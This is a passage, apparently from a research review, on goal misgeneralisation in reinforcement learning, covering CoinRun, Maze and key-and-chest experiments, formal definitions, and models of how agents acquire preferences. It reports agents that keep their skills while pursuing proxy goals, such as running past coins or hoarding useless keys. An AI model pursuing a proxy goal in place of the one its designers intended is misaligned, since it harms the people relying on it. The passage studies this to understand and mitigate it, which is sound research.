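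These arguments concern what could happen, and the most dramatic ones are about systems that did not exist at the time. A confused system is also not always safer than one that pursues the wrong goal. A self-driving car that loses its ability to recognise pedestrians can kill someone without pursuing any goal. The argument for treating goal misgeneralisation separately is that a more capable system would normally be confused less often, but could do more harm if it pursued the wrong goal.

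Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain how improving an agent could make matters worse. They consider an agent that chooses its actions by planning with two learned models. The transition model estimates

p(next state | present state, action),

which is the probability of each possible result of an action. The reward model estimates

p(reward | state).

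The agent uses the transition model to predict where a plan would lead and the reward model to judge how good that outcome would be. A better transition model makes its plans more reliable and so reduces capability misgeneralisation. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, more reliable plans bring the agent closer to the wrong result.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the maze with blue doors. Suppose the reward model assigns reward to red objects but not to doors, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one.

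| Transition model | Reaches a red object | Reaches the door by accident | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Good | 95% | 1% | 0.01 |

With the poor model, the agent often misjudges where its moves will take it and sometimes ends up at the door by luck. The better model removes most of these lucky mistakes, so the agent plans better and its intended return falls. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally improve generalisation may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

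The example is clearest for agents with a separate reward model. A PPO agent acts through a single policy network, so it is hard to improve its skills without also affecting its goal. A change in training that improves its skills, such as more varied levels, might also correct its goal. Ngo and colleagues offer the planner example as a source of intuition. It shows that better capabilities can make the outcome worse, but not that they usually do.

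### Why researchers used games

Games make it easier to tell the two failures apart. Langosco and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward function. Researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. Moving the coin in CoinRun leaves the obstacles and controls as they were, so an agent that avoids every obstacle but misses the coin has kept its general ability to play. In slides for a 2022 conference, they compared this with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's view of the screen.

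This kind of test is also easy and safe to run, because the Procgen games already existed, agents train on them quickly, and an agent that runs past a coin harms nobody.

Researchers built most of these tests to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little help in judging how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. They suggest a more systematic approach, in which researchers vary each of many features that stayed fixed during training and count how often the system has learned the wrong goal.

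### Is this just reliance on spurious features?

Machine learning researchers had known for years that networks rely on *spurious features*, which correlate with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. One skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another system was more likely to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays taken at hospitals with sicker patients. An agent that runs to the right because the coin was always there in training seems to be making the same mistake, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why this mistake needs a new name.

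The researchers who adopted the name largely accept the comparison. Shah and colleagues list the medical classifiers as possible cases of goal misgeneralisation, with goals such as "detect rulers". Langosco and colleagues trace both problems to training data that several solutions fit equally well, and expect methods for dealing with spurious features to help with wrong goals too. They reply to the sceptic that earlier work did not distinguish between a system that stops working and one that keeps working but pursues a different goal. These two failures can have very different consequences even when they have the same cause.

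Two games discussed earlier support this answer. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle played worse when the paddle stopped being informative. The CoinRun agents relied on the coin's usual position, and they still crossed the level skilfully when that position changed. Both groups relied on a spurious feature, but knowing this is not enough to predict whether an agent will lose its skills or misuse them.

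The argument for a separate category is much weaker for the medical classifiers than for agents. A network that detects rulers gives one wrong label and stops. Its mistake may be serious for the patient, but it doesn't competently pursue a goal over many steps, which was supposed to make wrong goals especially dangerous.

Even with agents, the classification can depend on how the failure is described. The AI Safety Camp team conceded in 2021 that someone could say their CoinRun agent lacked the skill of finding coins, and that failures probably lie on a spectrum between lost skills and wrong goals. They thought "wrong goal" was the more natural description because the agent avoided obstacles and reliably reached the end of the level. Answering a sceptic who preferred the other description would require a definition precise enough to test.

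## Can an agent keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal?

Researchers have trained several agents that play skilfully in a new setting but collect little of the intended reward. Deciding whether such an agent has the wrong goal or lacks a skill requires defining both. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. each published definitions in 2022, and these can give different answers when applied to the same agent.

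### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they use a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed in *Agents and Devices*, which builds on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can predict what a thing will do from its mechanism, or they can take what Dennett called the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics works better for predicting how a stone will fall, but a chess player's moves are easier to predict by assuming that the player wants to win.

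The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. One explanation is that the system is an agent, choosing actions that do well under some reward function R. The other is that it is a device, which follows a fixed rule d from observations to actions. The observer knows neither R nor d, so the test averages over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

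p_agent(τ) = the sum over all R of prior(R) × P(τ | R),

p_device(τ) = the sum over all d of prior(d) × P(τ | d).

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its intended reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its test trajectories.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle they steered through a grid containing coloured balloons. The device explanation assumed that the triangle could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the test clearly favoured the device explanation. It favoured the agent explanation when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and also when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

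Langosco and colleagues applied the test to a 20-by-20 grid where the agent must reach a goal cell. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, agent goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99.9% |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
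| Start moved, agent wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |

For the agent that goes to the old position, the difference of 15.9 means that its behaviour is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The device explanation fits the wandering agent slightly better, so the test classifies its failure as a loss of capability. The test also classifies the agent that finds the new position as goal-directed, and only its high intended reward distinguishes it from the agent with the wrong goal.

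The researchers scripted these trajectories to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the table shows that the test sorts clear cases correctly, but not how trained agents behave. The candidate goals also included every open cell in the grid, including the old position. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. They judged the agents they trained in Procgen games by watching their behaviour.

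### Could the agent have reached the intended goal?

Suppose someone moves the coin in CoinRun to a ledge that the agent never learned to reach, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Its behaviour looks purposeful and its reward is low, so the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. But the agent would have missed the coin whatever its goal was. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

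"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" provisionally defines a system as *capable* of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little effort compared with learning it from scratch. A system's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the system is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

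The definition applies to any learning system, and Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a simple program that books flights for a user called Alice. The program gives each flight a score,

w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × (1 if it flies at night),

and books the flight with the highest score. Alice's real preferences correspond to the weights −1, −5 and −3. She dislikes paying, dislikes night flights and dislikes stops most of all. In both training examples, the only non-stop flight is an expensive one at night, and she takes it. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Now offer the program two non-stop flights, one by day costing 4 units and one by night costing 9. Alice's weights give scores of −4 and −12, so she would fly by day. The other weights give 4 and 11, so a program that had learned them would book the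 night flight. It is clearly capable of doing what Alice wants, because someone would only need to change three numbers.

A neural network has no such numbers to change, and its capabilities are much harder to establish. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea to score agents. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent does no better than random actions. An agent with modest skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully. But the tester first has to measure the relevant capabilities separately, which few experiments on goal misgeneralisation have done.

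### How a wrong goal differs from a faulty reward

An agent can also pursue something its designers did not want because the reward function is misspecified and rewards it, as with the boat that went round in circles. The agent's score usually shows which problem it has. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralisation to feedback that was correct but incomplete.

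An agent's behaviour may look the same whether or not the reward function is wrong. If the designers had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level, it would also run past a coin in the middle. It would then be collecting its full reward, and the designers would need to correct the reward function. If they rewarded it for getting the coin, the reward function needs no correction, and they have to change something else about the training.

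Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before an agent can misgeneralise its goal:

1. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, and it simply fails in a new setting.
2. There must be a proxy goal that goes together with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new setting. An agent with a high training reward must be doing something that pays in training, so a wrong goal has to pay there too.

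*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) bases its formal definition on such a proxy. The two goals visibly differ only in a *distinguishing level*, where an agent pursuing the proxy earns clearly less intended reward than it could.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks need varied training and have many proxies for the intended goal. The failure is still not certain, because inductive bias may favour that goal.

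### Moving the coin

In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on modified Procgen games, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. CoinRun agents need far fewer training levels than that to perform equally well on new and familiar levels, so the first condition held.

In their CoinRun test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place instead of at the right-hand end. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without getting the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports that a CoinRun agent trained and published by other researchers behaved the same way.

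Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When the placement was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed the coin far less often. A reader of the 2021 post, adamShimi, estimated from its graph that failures fell to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often, which the experiment did not explain.

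An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they did not ignore the coin completely.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost no such effect. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. They used a different training method and a network with memory. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither team tested this. At most, the coin weakly influenced where the agents went.

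A sceptic could still say that the agents lacked the skill of finding coins. jbkjr and Langosco looked for evidence inside the published agent's network. One of the features they examined responded clearly to coins on ordinary levels, but on levels with moved coins they found no feature that responded to a coin regardless of its surroundings.

This fits the sceptic's account, but jbkjr and Langosco called the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's creators, pointed out in a comment that they had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effects. They could have overlooked a coin feature that still worked but had less influence than before. Hilton still had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of the agent.

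Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test: giving a fully trained agent a little practice with moved coins. If it learned to collect them much faster than a new agent, it would already have had most of the skill. The result with 2% random placement does not show whether agents had the skill beforehand, because those agents practised with moved coins throughout training, in about 2,000 levels.

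### Cheese, gems and keys

The second game was Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The mouse navigated the new mazes well but went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within larger regions around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable proxy for the cheese.

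In another version of Maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so no fixed position could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. This figure is based on 102 mazes and excludes those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent also chose by colour in an earlier version of the experiment, where it trained with a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem.

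This experiment shows that the agent's skills carried over and that it had a consistent preference. It is less clear that the preference was wrong. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, and neither test object was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers wanted lines.

The last game was a version of Heist modified into Matthew Barnett's maze of keys and chests, where only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the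 screen, while chests remained unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on the 2021 post, adamShimi suggested instead that the goal was to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with that goal would lose very little reward by leaving the chests until last, because with a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5%. In some episodes the agent chased its inventory display and gave up chests entirely, which is evidence against adamShimi's description. But Langosco and colleagues say only that this happened occasionally, and it could equally be a failure to tell the display from the maze.

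### Running through the wall

The CoinRun agents may have learned to go to the end of the level, but other descriptions also fit their behaviour. In training, the coin lay next to a tall wall, so they might have been heading for the wall or moving right. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was not trying to get to the wall.

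The critic had learned something different. Its predictions of return were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the predicted return was highest just before the wall and lower beyond it. The actor kept going because it uses the critic's predictions to learn during training, but not to choose its actions afterwards. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have mispredicted its behaviour. For the same reason, a critic with accurate predictions would not guarantee an actor with the right goal.

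"Move right" fits the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives, but it creates a difficulty for Langosco and colleagues' own definition because it is a direction rather than a place to reach. A rule such as "run right and jump over obstacles" also looks much like the wall-following rule that Orseau and colleagues' test classified as a device. But Orseau and colleagues argue that a purely reactive system can still be easier to describe by its goal. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without any search. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Avoiding moving enemies using only an image of the screen is also hard to write down as a simple rule, so the CoinRun agent may be closer to AlphaGo than to the wall-follower. Without the calculation, nobody can say whether the agent is better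 described as a device or by a goal.

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a reactive rule produced the behaviour. The agent only has to do some non-trivial task well, such as reaching the far end of a dangerous level.

### A misleading partner, useless shields and disappearing trees

Shah and colleagues added three examples from reinforcement learning. In the first, an agent has to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

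In the test, the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is an ordinary loss of capability.

Another team had trained this agent for a different purpose, which makes the example especially valuable. The training included an extra task of predicting the partner's position, but never rewarded the agent for following the partner. The evidence that the agent could have achieved the intended goal is weaker. With a misleading partner, it would have had to find the right order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as crossing the landscape and imitating another agent, and they do not report tuning it to explore.

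The second example is a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is a good strategy. Later in the episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, so the remaining shields are useless. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting them and picked up fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

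The agent could still collect apples, and did, though fewer. In training it had received reward for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two apart. The result was a matter of degree, which a simple division into right and wrong goals would miss. The agent did not always prefer shields to apples, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a range from "collect shields when there are monsters" to "always collect shields first".

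The third agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, in a grid that holds at most ten trees. New trees appear at each step with probability

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11),

where n is the number of trees left. With nine trees standing, the chance is about 29%. With one tree it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. The best strategy is to chop more slowly when trees are scarce.

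This agent never stopped learning, and there were no separate test levels. At first it chopped so poorly that trees remained plentiful, and any improvement in chopping raised its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to chop sustainably. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of a new tree growing to zero, the forest never recovered.

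Shah and colleagues describe the agent at its first peak as having a goal close to "chop trees as fast as possible". But it had hardly ever experienced a shortage of trees, so it may not have known how they grow back. Langosco and colleagues associate capabilities with understanding how the environment works, and by that standard not knowing this would be a lack of capability. The agent also needed a long period of further learning to correct its behaviour, so it is doubtful that it met Shah and colleagues' own requirement. Of their three examples, this one gives the weakest support for a wrong goal, though it clearly shows how an agent's own success can take it out of the conditions it learned in.

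### An agent with more than one goal

These judgements all rest on the agents' behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also studied the internal workings of one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

Mini and colleagues placed cheese outside that region and selected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner eventually separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, whereas an agent whose only goal was to reach the corner should have ignored it every time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the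 fork to the cheese also mattered, even though walls make it irrelevant to how long the journey takes. The agent seemed to go for the cheese when it looked close and to head for the corner otherwise.

The network contained information about both. About halfway through, it represented the maze as 128 grids of numbers, 11 of which tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced those 11 with the corresponding grids from other mazes. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a new location by raising a single number at the matching position in one of these grids, although this worked less well for locations far from the route to the corner.

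The researchers could redirect the agent's navigation without retraining it, which strengthens the case that it had kept its skills. This comes close to the quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition. But the result also weakens the case that the agent had one wrong goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that it had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

The result does not hold for the agents trained with cheese in only the corner square or the two-by-two region around it. They did not pursue cheese elsewhere, so "go to the corner" remains a good description of their behaviour. The agent trained on the larger region had to find the cheese within it, which may be why it learned to look for cheese.

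### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a competent agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new environment, because its past behaviour does not fully reveal its beliefs about how the world works.

Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each one succeeds with ordinary patients, and it wants the highest success rate. It now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that match the ordinary patients' results exactly. Their formulas give these success rates:

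| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

A system that had learned model 1 would choose B for the new patients, while one that had learned model 2 would choose A. Observers could not tell which model a system had learned by watching it treat ordinary patients, however long they watched. In some cases, though, behaviour in the old environment is enough to rule out a particular choice in the new one, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this.

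The argument also means that a bad choice in a new setting does not prove that the agent has the wrong goal. If model 1 is true and the system has learned model 2, it will choose the worse treatment while trying to do its best for the patient. A CoinRun agent that wanted the coin but was certain that coins are only at the far end would also run past one in the middle. The agent with the misleading partner is harder to explain this way, because it could see its losses as they happened, but it might have learned that its partner was always right. The experiments did not rule out these explanations, and doing so would require evidence of what the agent believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach with language models, judging their actions against both the facts and the beliefs inferred from inside the network.

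Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more basic objection that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal, because the answer depends on how the observer chooses to describe goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An observer can always add another condition and get a new goal that fits the same behaviour. The comparison with an ideal strategy also fails in some cases. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random behaves exactly like one trying its best to find some.

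Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network does not remove the problem. Researchers can train a second program to recognise goal-directed systems from their internal states, but they first have to choose which examples to call goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such a measurement shows anything more objective than how well a formal model fits the system.

Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this. They call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. jbkjr and Langosco likewise used "goal" informally, as a description that helps people predict what a system will do. On this view, two descriptions that always predict the same behaviour are equally good, and an experimenter has to distinguish between descriptions only when their predictions differ. The permeable wall distinguished "go to the wall" from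 "move right", but it could not distinguish between all the descriptions someone might think of later.

Describing an agent by its goals also produces predictions that could be false. The agent's choices between unfamiliar objects might have been too inconsistent to fit any set of preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving each object a single score for how strongly an agent preferred it. The scores were calculated without some pairs of objects, and in 89.7% of those pairs they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

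## What decides which goal an agent learns?

When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the reward cannot determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it depends on features the network learns easily or because the agent reaches it more often and so gets more feedback. Their experiments did not test these two explanations separately. Brown and Young trained 298 agents on different goals, many on two goals in succession, and measured what each agent preferred afterwards.

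### Mazes with coloured shapes

Each training episode took place in a new maze of eight by eight cells, which contained a goal object. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, and was red, blue or black, which gives 12 possible goals. The agent saw an image of the maze. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it had not reached the goal. An agent trained only on red crosses could not learn whether the reward was for red things, for crosses or only for red crosses.

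Brown and Young first trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. The remaining 190 agents also encountered distractors, which looked different from the goal and had no effect on the reward.

Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects. They used all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no training goal had. For each pair, they ran each agent for 100 episodes and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

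From these results they calculated the preference scores described earlier. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the agent should choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two options have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to choose either, and if one leads by a point, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing it. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. The scores were 89.7% accurate on withheld pairs, excluding pairs that the agent chose between almost evenly.

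### How training history shapes preferences

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average across the agents with one goal, the cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest. The maze walls were also black, so it was hard to identify a black goal by colour alone. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used here, tend to classify objects by shape.

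Goals learned early in training persisted after the reward changed. One agent was first rewarded for reaching a blue diamond, and later for reaching a red cross. It learned to value crosses, but it still valued blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The mazes in the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent had no chance to learn to avoid them.

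When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other features. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more strongly than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already heads for red objects can find the red cross without learning anything about its shape. The training curves fit this explanation. The return usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some pairs it did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

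Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order often changed the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

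### Predicting preferences with latent policy gradients

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one feature, such as red or cross, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

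If an object with value v is the only one in the maze, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The simulation trains on a goal by gradually changing the latent variables to increase

J = P + τ × h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).

The function h is highest when P is one half, so the second term discourages certainty, and τ sets the strength of that term. The rate at which J changes with v is (1 − τv) × P × (1 − P), which is zero when v = 1/τ. The goal's value therefore moves towards 1/τ and stops there.

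If all features are equally salient, meaning that they gain value equally fast, the two features of the goal share the increase:

increase for each feature = (target − present value of the goal) / 2.

Many combinations of feature values would bring the goal to its target, and training moves to the nearest one. Geometrically, this is a projection onto a flat surface. A second stage of training projects again from where the first ended.

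Suppose the target is 4 and every feature starts at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Training on the red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. The black cross is already worth 2, so the second stage has to add only 2 more points, one for cross and one for black. Red keeps its value because the second goal isn't red. The red cross ends up worth 5 and the black cross 4, so an agent that can see both would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though it was trained more recently on the black cross.

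The example also reproduces the other effects. The shared feature, cross, rises to 3 instead of 2, while black reaches only 1. Reversing the order would leave the black cross with the higher value. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 2 in either order.

Real features are not equally salient, and training on one can change the value of another. The full model describes both effects with a table of numbers, the saliency matrix S. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature that the goal has and a 0 for every other feature, and let w be the list of latent variables. The goal's value is φ · Sw, and training to the target changes w to

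w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value to fit the agents' observed choices. With their fitted matrix S and a starting value of zero, shape accounts for about 67% of the value of a red cross but only 44% of the value of a red diamond. This matches the preferences of the two agents trained on those goals, which is expected because the fit included their data.

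A stronger test of the model is to predict results for agents it was not fitted to. The next table compares the model with simpler alternatives, using a measure of error that is zero for perfect predictions. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted each model only to agents with one training stage, then used it to predict results for agents with two.

| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error, predicting two stages from one |
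|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model's predictions are much worse when it uses only the last stage of training, so an agent's earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference when the model is fitted to all agents. Goals are therefore *path dependent*, meaning they depend on the agent's training history, but the order of that history explains only a small part of the variation in preferences. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

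These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals. Much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier goals. Each agent had only one random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains in. Brown and Young argue that having so many similar combinations of goals serves much the same purpose as repeating each one. That is reasonable for the averages, but the preferences of a single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, could be due to chance.

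### Why did an earlier test favour colour?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which suggests a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the low resolution of the agent's view partly explained this. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem about a fifth. When the objects were visible, they were one to four coloured pixels in size, so the agent had very little shape to recognise.

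Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a version with small mazes, clearly visible objects and pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose it over the gem, while others still chose the gem. Most agents navigated well in both tests.

The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those two channels. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks much like the line it trained on, but a red line is barely visible to it. The agent would then choose a yellow gem over a red line because it can see the gem more clearly, even though the choice would look like a preference for yellow.

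To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly half the agents preferred each. Those that preferred green tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line, then the red line, then the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too.

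Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain one result. They trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where it is visible in only one colour channel. A yellow line looks the same in that channel, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem, but about half of them went for the gem.

Brown and Young's mazes differed from these in several ways. Each cell was 16 pixels wide, so shapes were much clearer than in the original gem-and-line test. Their red, blue and green objects each used a single colour channel, and their network had a different design. Nobody has tested which of these differences reversed the result. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in the simplified mazes still chose the yellow gem over the red line when both were easy to see. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that agents prefer colour or that they prefer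 shape.

The seed can also produce rare exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Researchers who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

### Looking inside the network

Tests of behaviour reveal only the preferences someone thought to test, so researchers have also looked for goals inside trained networks. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied which things on the screen affected the critic's prediction of success in an agent that failed only about one CoinRun level in 200.

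They used a method called attribution, in which they set all the activity in one layer of the network to zero, raised it in small steps to its actual level, and calculated how much each part contributed to the change in the prediction. They grouped parts that tended to contribute together and looked at the screens each group responded to most strongly. In the third of five image-processing layers, some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws and others to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the prediction, and hazards usually lowered it.

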